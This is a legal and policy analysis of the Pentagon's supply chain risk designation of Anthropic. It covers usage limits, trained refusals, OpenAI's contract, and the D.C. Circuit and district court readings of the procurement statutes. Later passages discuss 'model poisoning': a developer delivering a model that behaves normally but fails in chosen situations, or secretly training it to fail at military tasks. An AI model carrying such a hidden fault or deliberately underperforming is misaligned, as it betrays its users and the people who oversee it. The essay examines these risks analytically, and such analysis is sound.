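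Amodei agreed that the Department makes military decisions. The objection to the veto charge is that authority over the armed forces does not by itself include authority over what a private company sells them. A President can order an attack, but needs further legal power to make a company supply software for it. Anthropic accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and negotiate whatever terms it liked. The Department's authority over military decisions supports that freedom, but does not show that a company does wrong by offering a product with restrictions.

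The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war already restrict military uses of AI. If those rules are too weak, citizens can ask Congress to strengthen them. A company's usage limits let its managers set some of the rules instead. If every supplier wrote its own limits, a commander using several models would also have to remember a different set of rules for each.

Yet the executive can easily change some of the rules that officials rely on. The main rule on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and senior review, but does not ban such weapons. It is Department policy, so a Secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A President can do the same with Executive Order 12333, a central rule on intelligence gathering.

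The fact that a task is lawful also doesn't establish that a model is good enough to do it. The Department can fairly reply that its directive already requires realistic testing before anyone deploys an autonomous weapon, and that Claude ought to fail if it were as unreliable as Anthropic said. Anthropic's limit mattered in case the tests missed something or officials in a hurry relaxed them. Hegseth's January instruction to treat slowness as the greater risk made it more plausible that officials would relax the tests.

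**A supplier's extra limits give it a say in operations.** Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" have unclear boundaries. For example, a defensive system might choose which incoming drone to shoot down while a soldier watches and has two seconds to cancel the shot. The Department and Anthropic could disagree over whether that system is autonomous, and the Department's lawyers would have to take the company's interpretation into account.

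The D.C. Circuit majority pointed to a real disagreement of this kind, over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a recent operation abroad. In the majority's view, the disagreement left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The district court described what appears to be the same episode in more modest terms. An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor that supported the Department's operations, and Michael took the comment as questioning the use of Claude. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in it.

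Anthropic's contract gave it no veto during an operation. The company could not see the Department's prompts, so it might never have learned of a breach. Amodei also told the Department that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation.

The contract terms still had some effect. A department that keeps its contracts will not build an autonomous weapon around a model it has promised not to use in one. This gives a supplier influence over planning, often long before any operation, but not a veto.

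Trained refusals come closer to a veto because they can stop a task as it happens, as the CDC found with the commercial version of Claude. An "any lawful use" clause leaves these refusals in place, so they are a poor reason to demand the clause and a better reason to test models thoroughly and keep a second supplier ready.

**The military cannot let a supplier have a say in war.** Delay can cost lives, and a department that has built one model into its systems cannot quickly replace it. Thayer argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

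The Department's conduct counts against the premise. It had used Claude under both limits since 2024 and had expanded that use. After designating Anthropic, it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while American forces were fighting. Officials could answer that they accepted the limits when the technology was still on trial, and that wider use had made the same terms more dangerous. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the danger depends on how much the Department relies on one supplier.

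In the January memorandum, Hegseth ordered programme managers to buy AI systems whose parts they could replace quickly. If the Department can switch models in days, one lab's refusal to support autonomous weapons is only an inconvenience. The charge of a veto was strongest in early 2026, when Anthropic supplied the only frontier model in regular use on classified networks, and it weakened as other models arrived. Even in early 2026, it was an argument only for replacing the supplier. Whether a contract limit can also be a supply chain risk depends on the wording of two statutes.

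### The call "in real time"

The best evidence for a veto would be a demand by Anthropic to approve particular operations. Michael wrote in his March memorandum that the company had made such a demand, asserting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In support, he said in a court declaration on 24 March that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get permission for an exception to one of the two limits.

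Anthropic denied ever asking for any approval role. The district court found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage limits. It also read Michael's account as describing an offer to allow exceptions to those limits. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that the government's legal defence did not mention a "supposed missile conversation" between the two sides, and suggests that officials described events differently once they had to testify under oath.

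Suppose Michael remembered the meeting correctly. A swarm of drones approaches an American base, and the officers want Claude to choose targets and fire without waiting for a person. Under a fixed ban, they must rely on another system, and Anthropic has no part in the decision because the contract settled it months earlier. If the contract allows exceptions by phone, the officers can ask for one, but an Anthropic executive has to answer, understand the situation and agree before they can use Claude this way.

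The exception is more permissive than the ban, but it gives the company a much more active part in the battle. Anthropic could therefore have believed it was making a concession while the Department heard a demand for control, and both accounts of the meeting could be largely honest. This would also explain why Michael found the offer alarming even though accepting it would have given the Department more freedom.

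A better-drafted contract could avoid the telephone call. It could list exceptions, such as defence against missiles and drones. It could also let a senior commander override the limit in an emergency and require the Department to tell Anthropic afterwards. Anthropic would then depend on the Department's good faith, but it already did, because it could not see how the Department used Claude.

Even if Anthropic's leaders did propose such a call, Michael's account is weak support for the designation. The meeting took place three months earlier, and he kept negotiating with Anthropic throughout those months, so he evidently did not then see the proposal as a reason to end the talks.

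### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published parts of its contract on 28 February, the day after its agreement with the Pentagon. The excerpts, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), start from the rule Anthropic had refused, that the Department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nonetheless said it had three "red lines" of its own, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

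The contract mostly expresses these red lines by referring to existing rules. Its sentence on autonomous weapons bars OpenAI's system from directing a weapon independently only where a law, a regulation or the Department's policy "requires human control" of that weapon. The original sentence on surveillance ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", again in line with existing rules.

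Critics found this vague. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes speculation that the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's or even "completely toothless". On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the Department buys. Sam Altman also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services (The Intercept, 2026). OpenAI says that serving intelligence agencies would require a new agreement, although the two amended clauses it published do not mention those agencies.

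The company also says that later changes in law or policy would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published text supports this claim best for weapons testing, where it cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control and the reference to "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence are undated, so the Department could argue that they refer to whatever rules are in force at the time.

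| Matter | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's contract after 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses permitted by Anthropic's usage policy | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control |
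| Trained refusals | Yes, with changes for national security work | Yes |
| Technical control after deployment | None | OpenAI runs the service in the cloud and can update its safety systems |

OpenAI relies heavily on the last row. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, with safety software that OpenAI operates, including classifiers that detect forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, so a cloud service could not power one. Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle, but a weapon with a working data link could in principle receive instructions from a distant model.

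On paper, OpenAI has more practical power over military use than Anthropic had. It can check whether the Department crosses a red line, and it says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. If officials had mainly feared that a company might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them more than Anthropic's. They accepted it, which suggests they cared more about who defines the permitted uses. OpenAI let the law and the Department's own policies mostly define those uses, while Anthropic insisted on its own wording.

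Altman's public position also made OpenAI look less like a rival decision-maker. In early March he told staff who might approve of one military action and oppose another, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript obtained by CNBC and quoted by Techdirt. Officials may also have had unpublished assurances from OpenAI about the safety software. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 deals with technical control more directly than the "any lawful use" clause. It requires vendors to get government approval before disabling or modifying a model that warfighters depend on, which may restrict OpenAI's freedom to update its system.

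### Google and xAI

Much less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Department was already planning in January 2026 to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon said its May agreements with Google and with xAI's parent company, SpaceX, were for "lawful operational use". The deadline Hegseth set in January would in any case have required the clause in both companies' contracts by July.

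That phrase does not show whether Google or xAI obtained extra protections. OpenAI said it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every lab, and that several other labs broadly shared its red lines, so Google and xAI could have sought similar wording. Without the contracts, it is safer to conclude only that both accepted the general rule, possibly with conditions.

### Surveillance with purchased data

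The word "lawful" is least helpful where the law is unsettled, as it is for personal data that the government buys. Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations, web browsing and purchases. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it had bought.

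AI makes the gap matter more. An agency could already buy millions of location records, but it did not have enough analysts to study everyone in them. A language model working with other software could link the records to names, infer who attends which church or protest, and write a profile of each person. If the purchase was lawful, the agency could argue that the analysis was too. A contract for "any lawful use" would then permit what most people would call mass surveillance.

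OpenAI reported that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. An official who holds that view can fairly say that Anthropic was asking for a ban on something already illegal. But then writing the ban into the contract should have been a small concession. The Department's statement also depends on what it counts as surveillance. An agency that regards bought data as ordinary commercial information may not consider analysing it to be surveillance.

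OpenAI's amendment is good evidence that the word "lawful" did not settle which uses were acceptable. The original contract already required the Department to obey the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes, yet within days the two sides added a sentence about "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Department thereby accepted a limit that may go beyond existing law, less than a week after it broke with Anthropic over limits of that kind.

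The amendment still leaves the Department some room for interpretation. It covers "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance, so it may not cover an analysis of foreign data that also picks up data on many Americans. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which the Department could read as permitting whatever the law permits. OpenAI could answer that this reading would make the specific sentence on purchased data pointless. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance had no such phrase, but it left "mass" open to interpretation. Neither contract would stop an agency from doing the same analysis with another supplier's model.

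Congress could close the gap for every supplier at once. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it, and it died at the end of that Congress.

Civilian procurement rules were moving closer to the Pentagon's position. In March 2026 GSA proposed a contract clause that would let agencies use a supplier's AI system for any lawful government purpose. The clause would extend the same uncertainty to agencies that deal with Americans far more often than the military does, including those that enforce immigration and tax law.

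## What counts as a supply chain risk in law

In his memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic sought an operational veto by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms", and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk" in Section 3252. Judge Lin held that it does not. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under Section 4713, whose definition is almost identical except for a few important words.

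### The two definitions

| Element | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | Any stage from design to maintenance | Any stage from design to retirement |
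| To what | A national security system | Information technology products and services generally |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

Both definitions concern a risk, so an agency doesn't have to show that anyone has already tampered with a product. The supplier doesn't have to be the wrongdoer either. If a foreign intelligence service could secretly alter an honest company's software, that software would be a supply chain risk under either statute.

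Section 3252 covers only risks from an "adversary", a term the statute does not define or limit to foreign actors. An American company whose owner planned to cripple a missile system could presumably count. Section 4713 covers risks from "any person", so whether it applies to a supplier depends almost entirely on what the supplier might do.

To subvert something is to undermine it, usually in secret. "Manipulate" can have a similar meaning, but it can also mean to handle or control, as a surgeon manipulates an instrument. The appeal over Section 4713 depended largely on this ambiguity. "Manipulate" also replaces "degrade" in the last part of the definition and, unlike degrading a system, manipulating it doesn't necessarily make it work less well.

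The statutes also cover different systems. Section 3252 covers national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, to command forces or as part of a weapon, but not those used for routine business such as payroll. Section 4713 covers nearly every kind of information technology, including cloud services. If the Department used Claude only to process travel claims, Section 3252 would not apply, but Section 4713 could.

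### Purpose, procedure and reach

Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the military open to attack through the products it bought. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the 2010 Senate report warned of counterfeit or malicious code and other defects that suppliers might introduce. The Department's 2012 instructions described the source of the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

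The 2018 Act, FASCSA, extended similar powers to the rest of the government after agencies had struggled to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. It created two powers. Under the first, an interagency council can recommend that the government exclude a supplier, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of War or the Director of National Intelligence can then issue an exclusion order. Under the second, Section 4713, which Hegseth used, the head of one agency can exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases without a recommendation from the council.

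| Requirement | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may exclude a supplier | The Secretary of War and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Advice | A joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
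| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the class of purchases affected |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency head may delay in an urgent case |
| Notice to Congress | An explanation that includes the less intrusive measures considered | The same |
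| Reach | National security systems, including work as a subcontractor | The agency's contracts for information technology, and subcontracts for its work |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

The finding on less intrusive measures is meant to make exclusion a last resort. An agency worried about an AI model could test each new version more thoroughly, forbid updates without its approval, or keep a second supplier ready. It could also stop buying the product. Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made this last point at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May and argued that the Department did not also need to damage the company's reputation.

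Judge Lin found that Hegseth had not properly considered alternatives before using Section 3252. He had repeated the statutory wording that none were reasonably available, but the administrative record contained no discussion of them. He also sent identical letters to six congressional committees without the explanation that the statute requires.

The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. The Department's regulations assign it to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job. Judge Lin answered that the Department had not changed the regulation. The government called these errors harmless, but she thought they were too central to the process to assume they made no difference.

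Even a valid Section 3252 designation has limited reach. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a post on the law firm blog Wiley Connect, the Justice Department told the district court that a contractor could still use Claude in work for other customers. The contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for one of the Department of War's national security systems, provided that Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on the project. The Department of War could forbid that use, but not through the Section 3252 designation.

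That last concession fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. A developer that wanted to harm the military could corrupt its model to write flawed code for a weapon, and the designation would not have stopped a contractor from using that code.

### Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252

The district court's main statutory holding was that Section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Judge Lin relied on the words "adversary" and "subvert" and on the Senate report's concern with malicious code. Anthropic had openly told the Department what it would not permit.

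The government argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Judge Lin thought that nothing in the record supported this prediction, even with the greatest possible deference to the Department. She also reasoned that many technology suppliers could hide a fault in an update, so if stubborn bargaining were enough to make a supplier a potential adversary, the Secretary could designate almost any supplier he found difficult.

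Judge Lin's holding leaves open the case of a supplier that does harm openly. If a supplier announced in the middle of a battle that it was switching off the Department's radar software, and then did so, most people would call it sabotage even though it was not covert. Judge Lin did not have to decide such a case because Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model. Her opinion protects open disagreement about contract terms, and reading it as protecting every harmful act that a supplier commits openly would be a stretch.

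### The majority's reading of Section 4713

Anthropic argued in the D.C. Circuit that Section 4713's definition of a supply chain risk requires ill intent, because Congress wrote the section to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. Judge Gregory Katsas rejected this argument in an opinion that Judge Neomi Rao joined, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

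*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the key passages. The D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes a motive, and what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

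Under these meanings, the statute fits Claude closely. Anthropic counts as a person, and it arranges the design of an information technology product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. A government user who asks for one of those tasks and is refused cannot use that function. Anthropic's reason for training the refusal, whether caution, principle or a wish to harm the military, makes no difference.

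The text supports this reading. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", which suggests that it did not require malice for every act on the list. "Extract data" doesn't imply a particular motive either. Congress also chose broader words than the 2010 definition's "adversary" and "subvert".

A practical argument supports the same conclusion. Agencies can rarely prove what a supplier intends, and a commander who loses a tool during an operation faces the same problem whatever the supplier's reasons.

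The majority also wrote that the Department deserved "more deference" on national security assessments. That deference helps the Department when judges review how dangerous a supplier is, but it should not extend to the meaning of "manipulate", because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

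Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have held that Anthropic's conduct falls outside Section 4713. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority but read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Courts often do this when a general word ends a list. For example, a park rule against "cars, lorries and other vehicles" probably does not cover a child's tricycle.

Sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions are hostile acts, so on this approach "otherwise manipulate" also means a hostile act. According to the dissent, which CCIA quotes, the statute concerns "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Henderson had already said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*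 (2026).

The majority's point about "any person" does not rule out her reading. A criminal gang or a disgruntled employee can sabotage a product without being an adversary of the United States in the usual sense. Congress could have chosen the broader phrase to cover such people while still requiring a subversive act.

"Extract data" is harder for Judge Henderson to explain. Many companies collect information about how customers use their software and say so in their terms of service. An agency might reasonably regard this as a security risk even though nobody has deceived it. If the phrase covers such open collection, at least one act on the list does not require deception. To avoid that result, she has to read the phrase as limited to theft, although it does not say so.

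She also relied on legislative history, the committee reports and debates that precede a statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower threat. Frazier accepts that such history shows what worried members of Congress but does not settle a case, because they may have deliberately written a law broader than the problem that prompted it.

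### Why both results can stand

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit could both be right, because the two statutes define the risk differently. A supplier that openly restricts its product may count as "any person" who might "manipulate" it without being "an adversary" who might "subvert" a national security system. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and adopts Judge Henderson's reading, the two statutes will cover much the same conduct, though in different systems.

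The rulings are harder to reconcile on less intrusive measures. Both statutes require a finding on such measures in nearly the same words, and Michael's memorandum supplied most of the Department's reasons for both designations. Judge Lin found no sign that the Department had considered any alternative. The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's petition despite Dunbar's argument that the Department could have stopped buying Claude instead. Section 4713 covers more of the Department's systems, so a measure that is enough under one statute might not be enough under the other. But nobody at the Department seems to have explained this when Hegseth signed the designation.

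### Other ways to exclude a company

The government has several other ways to stop dealing with a company or to restrict its trade:

| Measure | Who decides | Usual ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | The agency that signed it | The government's convenience, or a breach by the company | The company loses that contract |
| Suspension or debarment | A designated official at an agency | Fraud, serious failure to perform or other evidence that the company is not responsible | No new contracts anywhere in the executive branch, usually for no more than three years |
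| List of Chinese military companies | Department of War | Links to China's armed forces or defence industry | Since June 2026, the Department may not sign contracts with the company |
| Entity List | Commerce Department, with other departments | Activities contrary to US security or foreign policy | Exporters need a licence to send the company American goods and technology |
| Ban on a named product | Usually Congress | Whatever persuades Congress | Set by each ban |

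The most obvious alternative to designation in Anthropic's case was ending a contract. An agency can usually end a contract without alleging fault, and the company can still compete for the next one. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasts the designation with winding down the relationship "through ordinary procurement channels".

The Department told Judge Lin that its ordinary powers would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. She noted that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that procurement rules already restrict subcontracts over $45,000 with companies the government has debarred or suspended. Those rules would have helped little here, because refusing a contract term is not a ground for debarment. But the Department could have tried to add a restriction on Claude to its own contracts, as it did with the "any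 lawful use" clause.

Debarment resembles the designation more closely, because both bar a company from future work and damage its reputation. Debarment applies to every executive agency, whereas the Section 4713 designation applies only to the Department of War, but debarment normally has an end date and a fuller procedure for contesting the allegations. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that the Department effectively debarred Anthropic without the process that debarment requires. The argument is stronger against Hegseth's ban of 27 February, which covered all business with military contractors, than against the formal designation, which left Anthropic free to sell to civilian agencies.

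The list of Chinese military companies is based on a company's connections rather than what its product might do. Hesai, a Shanghai company, makes lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses and help cars and robots detect obstacles. The Department never had to show that anyone could use these sensors to sabotage a military system. It listed Hesai in January 2024. Hesai denied any military ties and sued, and that October the Department removed it and immediately relisted it on revised grounds. A district judge upheld the new listing in July 2025. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit found a procedural error and returned the decision to the Department, but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

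The Entity List restricts what listed companies can receive from the United States. For example, exporters generally need a licence to sell them American chips. The list does not restrict federal purchasing, so an agency could in principle buy a listed company's product unless another rule forbids it.

### Applying the definitions to other suppliers

The readings lead to the same result for the foreign suppliers that Congress had in mind, but not for suppliers that act openly. The table assumes the product is in a system the statute covers.

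| Supplier | Section 3252, Judge Lin | Section 4713, majority | Section 4713, dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky in 2017 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Huawei in 2018 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Acronis AG in 2025 | Covered if a hostile state could exploit its software | Covered if anyone could | Covered if anyone could do so by deception |
| A cloud company that openly enforces its terms | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
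| A lab that openly trains a model to refuse more requests | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A lab that secretly trains a model to fail at military tasks | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Kaspersky makes antivirus software, which needs access to nearly every file on a computer and can send suspicious ones to the manufacturer. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the software. The department cited this access, alleged ties between company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could force the company to help. Kaspersky denied helping any government spy, but the risk did not depend only on its intentions, because Russian officials might have used its software without its consent.

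Homeland Security used its general authority over civilian agencies' cybersecurity to order the removal of Kaspersky's products. It could not use either supply chain statute, because Section 3252 applied only to defence agencies and Section 4713 did not yet exist. Congress banned the products by name in December 2017. Kaspersky argued that the ban was punishment without trial, which the Constitution forbids, but the D.C. Circuit rejected this in 2018, holding that Congress was protecting federal systems.

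American officials similarly feared that the Chinese state could use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, to spy on communications or disrupt networks. They pointed to a Chinese law that requires organisations to support intelligence work. Huawei denied that it would do so. The definitions don't require proof of a backdoor, so China's power over the company and the sensitive role of its equipment would probably have been enough to meet them.

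In 2018 Congress barred agencies from buying Huawei's equipment and from contracting with companies that use it in important parts of their systems. The ban goes well beyond either supply chain statute, since it can cover equipment that a contractor does not use for government work. The Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 for a different reason, alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. A company can therefore be under several designations at once, each based on different evidence.

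The first publicly known FASCSA order came in September 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Lawfare reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued it and that it covered only intelligence agencies' contracts. It was an exclusion order under the Act's other power, whereas Anthropic's designation was made under Section 4713. Acronis sells backup software, which copies customers' data, so an intelligence agency has reason to care who might gain access to the copies. The order shows that the government can limit an exclusion to its most sensitive agencies.

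The example of a cloud company is realistic. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. If Microsoft had warned the Department of War that it might do the same, it would meet the majority's definition, as a person who might "deny" the use of information technology. Judge Lin and Judge Henderson would presumably ask whether Microsoft had concealed anything, which it would not have done if it had given open warning.

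A cloud company can do more damage than Anthropic could, because it can stop a service while people are using it. The Department would have good reason to want protection, but it could require several months' notice before any suspension or keep a copy of its data with another provider. If either measure is available, the Department should find it hard to show that exclusion is necessary, even if the definition covers the company.

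In the last hard case, an AI lab retrains its model to be more careful about cyberattacks, and the new version refuses to analyse some software flaws that the old one would have examined. The lab makes the change to stop criminals from misusing the model, and tells the Department about it. On the majority's reading, the lab has still designed the product to decline some requests.

The result is less clear if the extra refusals are an accident of training. The phrase "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" suggests that somebody meant to shape the product, even if they meant no harm. A model that unexpectedly refuses harmless requests is unreliable, and the natural response is to fix it or buy another. But an agency may not be able to tell an intended refusal from an accidental one, particularly when the lab has trained the model on broad principles.

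At the hearing, Judge Katsas suggested that it didn't "really matter" whether the court focused on the model in use or a later one, according to Axios. He was right that a supplier's future products can pose a risk, since the definition covers what someone "may" do. But the Department decides whether to install a new Claude model and can keep the old one if the new one refuses too many requests. Keeping the old model gives the Department time to find another supplier, though some risk remains because an old model eventually falls behind.

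### Whether the majority's reading covers almost everyone

The cloud and AI cases suggest that the majority's definition could apply to most technology suppliers. Every developer arranges how its product works, and every product has limits. Even a word processor that locks when its licence expires denies its user a function. Judge Henderson made a similar objection, writing that on the majority's reading a contractor becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable.

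CCIA argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. Its members sell technology to the government and would benefit from a narrower law, but the objection does not depend on their interests. If ordinary licence terms meet the definition, it no longer distinguishes dangerous suppliers from others.

The government's side can reply that meeting the definition is only one step. An agency must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. It must inform Congress and defend its decision in court. An expired word processor licence would not justify exclusion under these requirements. The exclusion applies only to the agency's own supply chain. Thayer, who supports the designation, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that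 the Department must be able to make demands of a supplier on which its missions depend.

This reply would be convincing if courts examined the findings closely, but the Anthropic litigation gives reason to doubt that they will. Judge Lin found no reasoning behind the finding on less intrusive measures beyond the statute's own words, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation. If an agency can satisfy the requirement by repeating its wording, the requirement does little to narrow a broad definition.

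The government has rarely used these powers. Nearly eight years after Congress passed FASCSA, Acronis and Anthropic are the only suppliers publicly known to have faced them. The objection is therefore stronger as a claim that agencies can use the threat of designation in bargaining than as a prediction that they will exclude many suppliers. Hegseth first threatened Anthropic with designation and set a deadline for accepting his terms. Another agency could do the same in a dispute over licence conditions or security updates, and the supplier might give in without ever being designated.

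A court could take a position between the majority and the dissent by asking whether the supplier controls the product in a way the agency did not accept. The agency would not have to prove malice. A hidden fault or a sudden cut-off would still count as a supply chain risk, but a usage limit in a contract the agency had signed would not. Under this test, Anthropic's two contractual limits would fall outside the statute. Whether its trained refusals also did would depend on what the Department knew when it approved each model. Congress could write the same rule into Section 4713 by stating that a restriction the agency has agreed to is not manipulation.

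## Distrust as a ground for the designation

Under either statute, the Department needed a reason to think that somebody might interfere with its systems through Claude. Michael gave that reason in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026, the first business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the memorandum as the only analysis supporting the Section 3252 designation. The only supporting document that predated the order was a vendor's preliminary due diligence report of 26 February, and the court found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

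### The argument in the memorandum

Michael's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI models are opaque, so the Department cannot fully check what is inside them.
2. The company that makes a model can change how it behaves.
3. Anthropic objects to some uses of Claude that the law allows.
4. Anthropic has become hostile to the Department.
5. Anthropic may therefore make Claude fail, or behave differently, when the military needs it.

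He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company felt the Department had crossed its "redlines". The Department would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Michael also described how the risk had grown from what he first saw as a "potentially manageable" negotiation. In his account, it rose when Anthropic insisted on its usage limits, when it asked for a part in approving operations, when it took the dispute to the press, and when its leaders questioned the use of Claude in an operation. These are all things that people at Anthropic said or asked for, not faults that anyone found in the software.

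The first two premises are true of every frontier lab, and only the next two distinguish Anthropic. The conclusion covers two different events. Anthropic might secretly plant a fault in Claude, which would be sabotage by anyone's definition. Or it might openly train Claude to decline certain work, and an officer might run into the refusal at a bad moment. There is much better evidence for the second possibility than for the first.

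### How a model reaches a Pentagon system

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Anthropic described to the district court what happens once training is over, and the government did not dispute its account:

1. Anthropic gives the finished model to the Department or to a prime contractor.
2. The Department and outside cloud companies test the model. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
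3. If the Department approves the model, it goes into operational use on systems that Anthropic cannot reach.
4. When Anthropic has trained a newer model, the Department can put that one through the same process and replace the old one with it.

A deployed model's weights do not change with use. Its answers vary with the prompts and documents it receives, but it does not learn from them. Conventional software often gets small updates that change a few lines of code. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Department has to install all of it.

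Michael had also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. The company cannot introduce data into a model that the Department is already running. A static model does become less useful as the world changes, since its training data doesn't cover, say, a missile that entered service later. But this problem affects every lab's models, and accepting new versions fixes it.

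In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic added that it cannot operate or access the classifiers, probes or other monitoring tools that run alongside a deployed model. It also cannot read the Department's prompts, so it would have trouble choosing when to interrupt Claude even if it had a way to do so.

However, a static model can still be unsafe. A developer could deliver a model trained to behave normally in most situations and badly in a few, and it could fail months later without anyone at the company changing it.

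### From remote access to "model poisoning"

In the district court, the government first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude remotely, and later that it might introduce faults before delivery. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, did not repeat this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government was telling Judge Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might supply a new version with something harmful hidden in it.

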